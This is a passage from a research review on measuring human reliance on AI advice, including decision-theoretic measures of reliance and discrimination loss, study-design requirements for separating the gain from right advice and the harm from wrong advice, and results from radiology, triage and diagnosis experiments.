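The better strategy produces 70 more right decisions but also four times as much over-reliance. A study that reported only over-reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses the term, would rank this strategy as worse.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to the same contradiction in published research. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the result suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers who apply the common definition to such results have concluded that the main problem is that people accept wrong advice.

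If the people in the example knew that the AI was 80% accurate and they were 68% accurate, and assumed that its errors were independent of theirs, they would estimate that the AI was right in 65% of the disagreements, which is close to the actual two thirds. But someone who wrongly believed their own accuracy was 85% would estimate only 41% and keep their own answers. That would be reasonable given their belief, but it would make them less accurate than following the AI.

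### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Guo and colleagues treat each final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the AI's and the person's own first answer. They evaluate people's strategies by comparing them with that of an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how often each recommendation is right in each kind of situation.

The running example needs one more detail to show how this works. Suppose the cases are images, and people can see whether an image is clear or blurred. The 360 disagreements divide as follows:

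| | AI right | Person right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 224 | 56 | 280 |
| Blurred images | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| All disagreements | 240 | 120 | 360 |

The *reliance level* is the same as the switch fraction, here 110 / 360, or 31%.

The *rational baseline* is the best score a person can get by always choosing the same recommender. Here it is the AI's 80%, which is also the score a team must beat to achieve complementarity.

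The *rational benchmark* is the best score someone could get by also using the details of each case. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on clear images and the person on blurred ones, which gives 224 + 64 = 288 right decisions. Adding the 560 cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start brings the total to 848, or 84.8%.

This decision-maker follows the AI in 280 of the 360 disagreements, so the *appropriate reliance level* is 78%. Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as a reliance level above this and under-reliance as one below it. The people in the example have a reliance level of 31%, so they under-rely heavily.

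The *value of rational complementation* is the benchmark minus the baseline, or 4.8 percentage points, and is the most that combining the two recommendations can add to the better one. It can't be negative, because a perfectly rational decision-maker can always ignore information that doesn't help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore says that any failure to achieve complementarity must come from how people use the advice.

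The last quantity is the *mis-reliant rational benchmark*, the best score possible at people's actual reliance level. A rational decision-maker limited to following the AI 110 times would do so only on clear images, and would be right on 88 of them. Keeping the person's answer on the other 170 clear images adds 34 right decisions, and keeping it on the blurred images adds 64. With the 560 from before, the total is 746, or 74.6%.

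The people in the example scored 73%, which is 11.8 points below the rational benchmark. Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall into two losses, both expressed as multiples of the value of complementation:

**reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ value of complementation** = (84.8 − 74.6) / 4.8 = 2.1

**discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ value of complementation** = (74.6 − 73) / 4.8 = 0.3

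Reliance loss is how much the score drops because the person follows the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is how much it drops because they follow it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure both by the score because a reliance level far from the ideal may barely lower it. For example, if the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would produce the same score.

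How the gap divides between the two losses depends on which problem we correct first. In the example, reliance loss is much larger, which suggests that people mainly need to follow the AI more. But suppose people kept their 110 switches and added 170 more at random from the remaining 250 disagreements. They would reach the appropriate reliance level but score only 77.8%. Following the AI more often would then close 4.8 points of the gap, and choosing the right cases would close the other seven. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

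### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues estimate the benchmarks from each experiment's own data. If there are only a few kinds of cases, they can simply count how often each recommender was right on each kind. But if every case is unique, such as a hotel review, the rational decision-maker effectively knows how each one turned out. The resulting benchmark is an upper bound, and it reintroduces the hindsight that strategy grading is meant to avoid. In the running example, this would raise the benchmark from 84.8% to 92%, since either the person or the AI is right on 920 cases.

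Guo and colleagues estimate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they held back. They use the upper bound in their main analysis and report that their conclusions also hold with the lower one. The direction of their findings is therefore more reliable than the size of any gap.

Lai and Tan's participants each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. Without help they were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Showing people the AI's prediction raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Accuracy was higher when the prediction came with similar reviews as examples (69.7%), a heatmap highlighting important words (72.5%), or a statement of the AI's accuracy (74.6%).

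Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone did better than the people in every condition, and that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by adding human judgement. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. The improvements Lai and Tan measured were real, but they mostly brought people closer to the performance they could have reached by always following the AI's advice.

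Guo and colleagues also found that the heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance loss, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy statement. Lai and Tan's own figures confirm that people with the heatmap discriminated poorly. They followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews, which works out to about 79% of its right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. It is less clear why the accuracy statement would help, since participants saw the same 87% for every review. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned something from it about how the AI's predictions relate to the truth.

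In the law school admission test (LSAT) task from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI was right on 65% of 20 questions, about as often as unaided people. The paper suggested that explanations may have failed to help because they made people accept too much advice. Accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and teams achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over the better partner working alone. Making people more sceptical in general would therefore not help much, so explanations should help them recognise where the AI is likely to fail.

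In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked online workers to predict whether offenders would be arrested again within three years. The cases came from a sample of 3,523 offenders in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were re-arrested. One group saw a tool's risk estimate with the offender's profile, while the other made a prediction before seeing the estimate. The two groups' performance was nearly identical, and the researchers found no evidence that seeing the estimate first made people stick more closely to it.

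Guo and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the two groups. The benchmarks differed between the groups, so equal scores did not mean equally good use of the AI. People who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first may therefore improve how much people rely on the AI without helping them choose when to rely on it.

They also conclude that people were better at estimating the probability of re-arrest than at giving a yes-or-no prediction. Some of this difference may come from the scoring rule, which subtracts the squared error from 1. A person who gave the same answer for every offender would score about 0.76 with "42%" but 0.58 with "no".

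### Why the consequences still matter

The outcome split is still useful because the harm from wrong advice, h, measures what happens to decisions when the AI is wrong, whether or not anyone is to blame. This is essential for a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

In the running example, a person with no further information about the cases does best by always following the AI. Average uplift then rises from 5 points to 12, but the harm from wrong advice rises from 15 points to 60, because people who used to catch 90 of the AI's 200 errors now catch none. A hospital that counted on human review as a safeguard would need to know this, even though its reviewers had done nothing wrong.

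The best strategy also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose an AI says a scan is clear, the radiologist suspects cancer, and the AI is right in two thirds of such disagreements. Following the AI would lead to fewer errors, but they would be missed cancers rather than unnecessary follow-up tests. Following it is better only if a missed cancer is less than twice as bad as an unnecessary test, and few people would accept that. Guo and colleagues' framework can include such costs in its scoring rule, but someone has to set them. Those costs don't change the number of decisions that wrong advice spoiled.

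Strategy grading helps designers decide whether people should follow the AI more, less or on different cases. The outcome split shows whether the remaining errors are acceptable, but a high h alone is not evidence that people behaved unreasonably. The term "over-reliance" obscures this because it describes a bad result as bad judgement.

### What data each approach needs

| Data | Average uplift | Gain and harm, b and h | Reliance and discrimination loss |
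|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to each case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions with and without advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI's advice on each case | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person's own answer to each case they later decide with advice | No | No | Yes, or an estimate |
| The information people had about each case | No | No | Yes |
| A score for every possible result | No | No | Yes |

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies in which researchers collect only the data needed for the first column. They check whether people do better with the AI than without it, and avoid measuring over-reliance.

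Guo and colleagues illustrate the fuller requirements with an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each make 20 predictions alone and then repeat them with AI advice, giving 4,000 observations. If an experiment did not collect first answers, their method can use the answers people gave to the same case without help. Their framework doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle between their own answer and the AI's. It also needs a precisely defined task, which many experiments lack. Jessica Hullman (2024) argues in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* that loosely defined tasks are a common reason studies of this kind produce uninformative results.

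Outside the laboratory, the decision can prevent anyone from learning the right answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that detaining a defendant before trial prevents them from reoffending, so nobody learns what they would have done if released. The recorded answer may also measure the wrong thing. Many healthcare systems use predicted costs to estimate how ill patients are. A nurse who overrides a low cost prediction for a very sick patient could be right about the patient's needs, but if the patient's bills turn out to be low, the nurse would still count as having rejected right advice.

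## How must a study be designed to measure gain and harm separately?

To measure the gain from right advice and the harm from wrong advice separately, researchers need to know how people would have done on the same cases without advice. Raees and Papangelis found that only about five of the 22 studies in their review compared accuracy with and without advice.

### Why the unaided comparison matters

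Suppose researchers give advice to everyone in the running example. They would find that people get 80% of cases right when the advice is right and 45% when it is wrong, and they might conclude that wrong advice costs 35 points of accuracy. But this difference has three parts:

**aided accuracy with right advice − aided accuracy with wrong advice = b + h + (u_R − u_W)**

The last part is the difference in difficulty, which is how much better people do without advice on the cases the AI gets right than on the cases it gets wrong. In the example, the 35 points consist of a gain of 10, a harm of 15 and a difference in difficulty of 10, so the true harm is less than half of what the researchers would have reported.

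Aided results alone can't reveal the size of each part. All three sets of unaided results below are consistent with the same aided accuracy of 80% and 45%:

| Unaided accuracy, advice right | Unaided accuracy, advice wrong | Gain, b | Harm, h | Difference in difficulty | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 45% | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 65% | 65% | 15 | 20 | 0 | 8 |

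In the middle row, people ignore the advice completely. They do badly where the AI is wrong only because those cases are hard for them too.

AI models tend to make mistakes on cases that people also find hard. In their reanalysis of the British mammography trial, Povyakalo and colleagues classified a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the software. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Anyone who looked only at the aided readings could easily blame the software for misses that would have happened anyway.

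Showing right advice to some people and wrong advice to others on the same cases keeps differences in case difficulty from affecting the comparison. But the difference between the two groups still combines the gain from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. This is true of *Trust or Verify?*, which gives some doctors recommendations with deliberate errors and others recommendations without them.

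### Answering first or seeing the advice at once

If people answer before they see the advice, their answers show how each person does on each case without the AI. But if people become attached to their first answers, the study will underestimate both the gain and the harm from a tool that shows its advice from the start.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The table shows their final accuracy on the findings for which the researchers considered the right answers most reliable.

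| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| AI's answers shown after a first answer | 94% | 66% |

We would expect this pattern if answering first weakens the influence of advice, but with so few radiologists it could be due to chance. The figures in the last column have standard errors of two and four points. Stronger evidence is that the radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although more than a thousand disagreed with the AI. Judging by these revisions alone, the advice made almost no difference.

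Fogliato and colleagues note that earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. In one, people accepted wrong advice less often if they gave their own answer before seeing it, but the re-arrest experiment found no such effect.

If people see the advice at once, the unaided decisions have to come from another session or from other people.

### The same people or separate groups

When separate groups work with and without advice, nobody can remember a case from the other condition. However, people differ in skill, so researchers need more of them to tell the effect of the advice from differences between the groups. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives an example comparing two diagnostic tests. If eight readers each read 134 cases with both tests, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With separate groups, the same chance requires 20 readers,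 ten per test, and 135 cases. Separate groups are still more common. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed 189 trials that randomised the decision-makers, of which 124 used separate groups and 65 had the same people work in both conditions.

People who see the same cases twice may remember them, so researchers leave a gap between sessions, called a *washout*. In radiology, this is often at least a month, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. But participants can drop out during a long washout. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of the 68 participants did not return after 28 days. If the people who drop out respond to advice differently from those who stay, the results will be biased.

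The order of the sessions matters too. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists always read the scans without the AI first and with it later the same week, so that remembering its predictions couldn't influence their unaided readings. But with this order, any improvement from practice or from a second look at the scan counts as a benefit of the AI.

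*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used three designs to check the weaknesses of each against the others. In total, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

| What each radiologist did | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Read different patients in each condition, 15 at a time | Nobody reads the same patient with and without the AI |
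| Read the same 60 patients in every condition, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember patients or predictions |
| Read 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | The effect of the AI is mixed with that of a second look |

The first design still allows a fair comparison over the whole group, because the patients each radiologist reads with the AI are chosen at random. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the washout worked. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's prediction when they saw it in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one.

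### Real errors or planted errors

Using a real model's predictions is the right way to estimate how much harm a particular tool does, because the errors occur on the same cases as they would in practice. But the gain and the harm then come from different cases, which makes it hard to compare how people respond to right and wrong advice, even with an unaided comparison. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which analysed data from 140 of the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. They suggest that future studies set the predictions artificially.

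Planted errors let researchers test right and wrong advice on the same case and collect as many errors as they need. Seven of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI. But planted errors can make the harm look too large or too small. Cases that a real AI would get right tend to be easier, so if researchers plant errors on them, people will have more right answers to lose. In the running example, people get 70% of such cases right without advice, compared with 60% of the cases the AI really gets wrong. If they still abandon a quarter of their right answers, the measured harm rises from 15 points to 17.5. If the planted errors are cruder than a real model's errors, people will spot them more easily and the study will underestimate the harm.

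### Reweighting to a realistic error rate

Researchers who plant errors often include far more of them than a real AI would make. The average uplift in the study then says little about the tool in practice, but they can recalculate it from the gain and the harm. Suppose the advice is wrong in half of the cases in an experiment, with a gain of 10 points and a harm of 15:

uplift in the experiment = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 points

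If the real AI is wrong in only 10% of cases, the gain and the harm stay the same but their weights change:

reweighted uplift = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 points

So advice that lowers accuracy in the experiment could raise it in practice.

This only works if people treat advice in the same way at both error rates, and the experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues cite suggest that they don't. People who rarely see an error may check the advice less. Suppose that when errors are rare, people accept right advice on two thirds of the cases they had wrong, instead of one third, and wrong advice on three quarters of the cases they had right, instead of one quarter. With the unaided accuracies of the running example, the gain is then 20 points and the harm is 45:

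actual uplift = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 45 = 13.5 points

The reweighted figure would underestimate both the gain and the harm. It would put the number of decisions spoiled by wrong advice at 15 in every 1,000, when the real number would be 45.

A study can check for this by giving a second group advice with a realistic error rate. That group will see too few errors for the study to measure harm precisely, but plenty of right advice. If its gain differs from the first group's, the two groups probably respond differently to wrong advice too.

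### Why more people don't make up for few errors

A study with 50 cases and a real AI that is wrong 10% of the time has five cases with wrong advice. The median trial in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each, so at the same error rate each person would see about three wrong recommendations.

If everyone sees the same five errors, the result depends heavily on which five they are. In a simple model in which everyone sees every case, the uncertainty has three sources:

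**variance of measured harm = (case variance ÷ C) + (person variance ÷ N) + (remaining variance ÷ (C × N))**

C is the number of different cases with wrong advice, and N is the number of people. Suppose the standard deviation of the harm is 20 points between cases, 10 points between people, and 50 points for the remaining variation.

| People | Cases with wrong advice | Standard error of the harm |
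|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 9.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.9 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely improves the estimate, while using ten times as many cases cuts the standard error by more than half. With five cases, the standard error stays at 8.9 points or more however many people take part, which is too imprecise to distinguish a harm of 15 points from no harm.

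Researchers often overlook the need for enough cases as well as enough participants. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that the usual sample size calculations don't treat cases as a source of random variation. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* advises that replications must often use more cases, not just new participants. If each person has time for only a few cases, researchers can show different people different AI errors from a large pool.

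Even a very large study can include few cases where the AI is seriously wrong. Yu and colleagues measured how much an AI's predictions improved radiologists' estimates on a 100-point scale. They had 176,130 assessments where the AI was within 20 points of the expert answer, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect was less than half a point wide. They had only 371 assessments where the AI was off by more than 80 points, and the interval was about 15 points wide.

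The analysis also has to allow for the fact that answers from the same person, or about the same case, tend to resemble each other. A common method is a *mixed-effects model*, which gives each person and each case its own adjustment, called a *random effect*. A basic version is:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × (advice shown) + β₂ × (AI wrong) + β₃ × (advice shown and AI wrong) + person effect + case effect

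Here β₁ is the effect of right advice, β₁ + β₃ is the effect of wrong advice, and β₂ is the difference in difficulty between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Researchers then convert the results into percentage points to obtain b and h. They should also let the effect of advice vary between people and between cases, because otherwise the estimate of harm will usually look more certain than it is. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used random effects for both patients and clinicians. Yu and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for similarity among results from the same person and among results on the same case.

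### Grouping people by the results under study

Unaided accuracy is partly luck, so a study can't reliably show whether advice helps weaker or stronger people more by sorting people on that accuracy and comparing how much each group improves. Someone who does unusually badly without the AI will look unskilled, and when they perform at their normal level with it, the AI will seem to have helped them a lot. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

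Measuring skill and improvement on the same cases can be misleading, as Yu and colleagues showed. When they did this, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points more improvement. They found no significant relationship when they used separate cases.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same principle to all 227 radiologists, measuring each one's skill for a given patient from their answers about all other patients. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, but the relationship was statistically significant only after Martin accounted for how closely each radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy.

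The reanalysis of the mammography trial is open to the same objection. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. But they used the same unaided readings to identify these readers and to measure how much their performance changed. They also chose the dividing line after seeing which readers the software seemed to help or hinder. They argue that regression to the mean had little influence because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found. The p-value was 0.08, however, which is only weak evidence of no correlation.

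### When the right answer is uncertain

All these calculations assume that researchers know which advice was right. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that doctors choose whom to test further partly based on the original diagnosis. They therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each condition, and counted a condition as present if the average estimate was above 50%. They call the result a diagnostic standard rather than the truth.

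Mistakes in the standard used to judge the AI's advice affect the measured harm much more than the measured gain, because wrong advice is much rarer than right advice. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the standard is wrong on a random 2% of them. The researchers will count 19 right recommendations as wrong and one wrong recommendation as right. Of the 68 recommendations they count as wrong, 28% are actually right, and if people improve by following those, the study will count the improvement as harm. If the true gain is 5 points and the true harm is 40, the study will report a harm of about 30 points.

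The experts who set the standard should also work without seeing the AI's answers. Otherwise they may adopt some of its errors, which would then count as right advice.

Researchers can limit the analysis to clear cases, as Fogliato and colleagues did for the results in the table above. But this may exclude the cases where advice has the most influence. When the AI flagged a finding on which the researchers expected experts to disagree, radiologists reported it 73% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 64% if they answered before seeing it. The timing made almost no difference for the other findings.

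Advice can also be partly right. Researchers can score each part separately, as Fogliato and colleagues did with the 33 findings on each X-ray. However, Yu and colleagues warn that a prediction about one condition may influence what radiologists decide about another. Researchers can also group advice by the size of its error instead of calling it right or wrong.

Some decisions have no single right answer. In the sepsis study, clinicians chose treatments for a series of patient cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. The researchers used the unaided decisions that agreed with the AI to estimate how good the results would be if clinicians always followed its advice, and classified the advice on each case as good or poor based on that estimate. The measured gain and harm depend on the cut-off between good and poor advice, so researchers should check whether a different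 cut-off changes the result.

### What a study should report

- Aided and unaided accuracy, separately for right and wrong advice, with the number of different cases in each group as well as the number of decisions.
- The gain and the harm, with confidence intervals that allow for differences between people and between cases.
- When people saw the advice, whether the unaided decisions came from the same people and cases, and the order and timing of any repeated sessions.
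- Whether the errors were real or planted, how common they were, and what people knew about the AI's accuracy.
- How the researchers determined the right answers, and whether the experts who set them had seen the AI's output.
- Which comparisons between groups the researchers planned before they saw the results.
- The number of decisions in each of the eight possible outcomes, if people gave a first answer, so that others can calculate different measures.

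## How much does right advice help and wrong advice hurt in experiments?

In experiments that compare people with and without AI advice, right advice typically raises accuracy by about 5 to 18 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by about 5 to more than 30 points. These ranges leave out some of the best-known experiments, in which everyone received advice, because there is no record of how accurate the participants would have been alone.

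### Ten datasets combined

The broadest estimate comes from Berger and colleagues, who reanalysed data from eight earlier studies, divided into ten datasets. The data cover more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Most of the AI systems were small models built for a single task, and the only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5.

| Task | Who decided | AI | AI accuracy | Year of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
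| Spot fake hotel reviews | Online workers | Simple text classifier | 87% | 2019 |
| Judge whether beer and book reviews are positive (two datasets) | Online workers | RoBERTa text classifier | 84% | 2021 |
| Decide whether to biopsy a skin lesion | Dermatologists | Image network (ResNet-18) | 83% | 2022 |
| Tell melanomas from moles | Dermatologists | Image network (ResNet50) | 80% | 2024 |
| Classify growths seen in a colonoscopy (two datasets) | Experts and non-experts | Colonoscopy software | 79% | 2022 |
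| Spot deepfake videos | Online participants | Winner of a detection contest | 78% | 2022 |
| Predict re-arrest | Online workers | Regression model | 67% | 2021 |
| Judge political headlines | US public | ChatGPT 3.5 | 52% | 2024 |

On average, the AI was right on 77% of cases. The gain and the harm follow from comparisons that Berger and colleagues made with an alternative procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. They report how much better or worse the tree did than people alone, and how much better or worse it did than people with advice. The difference between the two is the effect of advice:

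| | Tree minus people alone | Tree minus people with advice | People with advice minus people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +15.9 | +10.4 | +5.5 |
| AI wrong | −17.2 | −11.9 | −5.3 |

So the gain from right advice is 5.5 points and the harm from wrong advice is 5.3. Advice helped on average mainly because it was right more than three times as often as it was wrong:

average uplift = 0.77 × 5.5 − 0.23 × 5.3 = 3.0 points

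These effects are small because people rarely changed their minds. When the AI contradicted a wrong first answer, people adopted its right advice only 34% of the time. When it contradicted a right first answer, they rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. (The people in the running example are similar, at 33% and 75%.)

Even these rates probably overstate the influence of the advice. The person was wrong and the AI right in 21% of all cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%. If people had switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the first group and 20% of the second, the gain from right advice would have been about 9 points and the harm from wrong advice about 11, roughly twice the measured changes in accuracy.

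Chance changes of mind may explain part of this gap. In the colonoscopy study, for example, doctors judged the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart. A doctor who disagreed with the AI the first time and happened to answer differently the second time would count as having adopted its advice. A doctor who first agreed with the AI and then changed their answer would not count at all, because the adoption rates cover only disagreements. Both kinds of change affect accuracy, so the estimates of 5.5 and 5.3 points are more trustworthy than the adoption rates.

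### X-rays and mammograms

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Each participant assessed three arm or hand examinations, drawn at random from a pool of 21. They first judged the images without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage.

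The AI was an image network that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 hospital examinations. The paper appeared in 2025, but its data are from 2021.

| | Accuracy before AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (12 examinations) | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| AI wrong (9 examinations) | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 |

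Right advice raised accuracy by similar amounts for students (13.0 points) and qualified radiographers (14.7 points). Wrong advice appeared to hurt students more, lowering their accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for qualified radiographers. Students also said more often that the AI had changed their minds.

Unusually, participants working alone did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. The AI's advice was therefore right where people most needed help, which may be why such an inaccurate system still raised their average accuracy.

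The gain from right advice is more certain than the harm from wrong advice. The gain was statistically significant, but the figure for wrong advice comes from nine examinations and 92 final decisions. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the table gives a total of 52 correct final decisions when the AI was wrong, but its counts for students and qualified radiographers add up to 48.

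The design may also make the AI look more helpful than it was. Participants first answered about single images, then gave their final answers about the whole examination after looking at all its images again. This second look could have inflated the gain and hidden some of the harm.

A small study of breast screening found much greater harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The misleading advice was the absence of a warning, as with the silent alarms in Skitka's flight simulation. The researchers deliberately included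 many AI errors, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

#### Experiments in which everyone received advice

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed that wrong advice can mislead experts. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

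| Experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Every rating came with a suggestion, so the table's 60-point gap between right and wrong advice for inexperienced radiologists combines the gain from right advice, the harm from wrong advice and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. Suppose the sets were equally hard. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right alone, the gain is about 20 points and the harm about 40. If they would have got 75% right, the gain is about 5 and the harm about 55. The harm is probably large in either case, but we can't determine its size from this experiment.

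In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) also gave every participant advice. The 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed the same eight chest X-rays, with right advice on six and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

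Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points more accurate. The X-rays that came with wrong advice were chosen at random, so each gap equals the gain from right advice plus the harm from wrong advice.

The label made no significant difference to accuracy, even though radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when they thought it came from an AI. This suggests that some of the harm comes from receiving confident advice from any source before forming an opinion. Sánchez reports another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

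Doctors in Gaube's experiment varied widely in how they responded to wrong advice. About 28% of radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, while another 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Some of this variation is luck, because each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

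### Risk scores and lists of possible diagnoses

Hospitals use AI to help nurses decide which patients need urgent attention. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases. Participants worked with no AI, an AI prediction of emergency risk, AI notes highlighting important data, or both the prediction and the notes.

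This experiment measured participants' concern about each patient, rated from 1 to 10, rather than their accuracy. Their performance counted as better when they rated emergencies higher and other patients lower. Compared with having no AI, they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop means they rated emergencies as no more worrying than other cases, and a larger drop means they rated emergencies as less worrying.

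These percentages describe the best and worst predictions rather than typical ones, and they can't be compared with the gains and harms in other studies. But they do show how much an AI can harm performance on cases that people handle well alone. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without AI, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge them. Showing the notes alongside the prediction made no significant difference.

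*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports a Japanese trial in which the gain from right advice and the harm from wrong advice nearly cancelled. In the trial, 22 doctors read written summaries of 16 real patients and had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. An answer counted as right if one of the diagnoses was correct. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw a list of ten possible diagnoses for each case, produced by an automated system that had taken the patient's medical history. The researchers picked the cases so that exactly half of the lists contained the right diagnosis.

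| | Correct without the list | Correct with the list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List includes the right diagnosis | 72.7% | 84.1% | +11.4 |
| List does not include it | 38.6% | 30.7% | −8.0 |
| All cases | 56.3% | 57.4% | +1.1 |

(The first row appears to be missing one correct answer from the group without the list. The paper's totals imply 73.9%, which would make the gain 10.2 points.)

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the trial is too small to establish either a gain or a harm. The almost flat average is also only weak evidence that the lists had no effect. It depends heavily on the share of wrong lists, which the researchers set at half. If right lists raised accuracy by 10.2 points and wrong lists lowered it by 8.0, lists that were right 80% of the time would raise it by 6.6 points on average.

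### Language models

Language models can give a fluent argument for a diagnosis, which might make their errors more persuasive. Few experiments have measured the effects of their right and wrong advice on accuracy separately.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately inserted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

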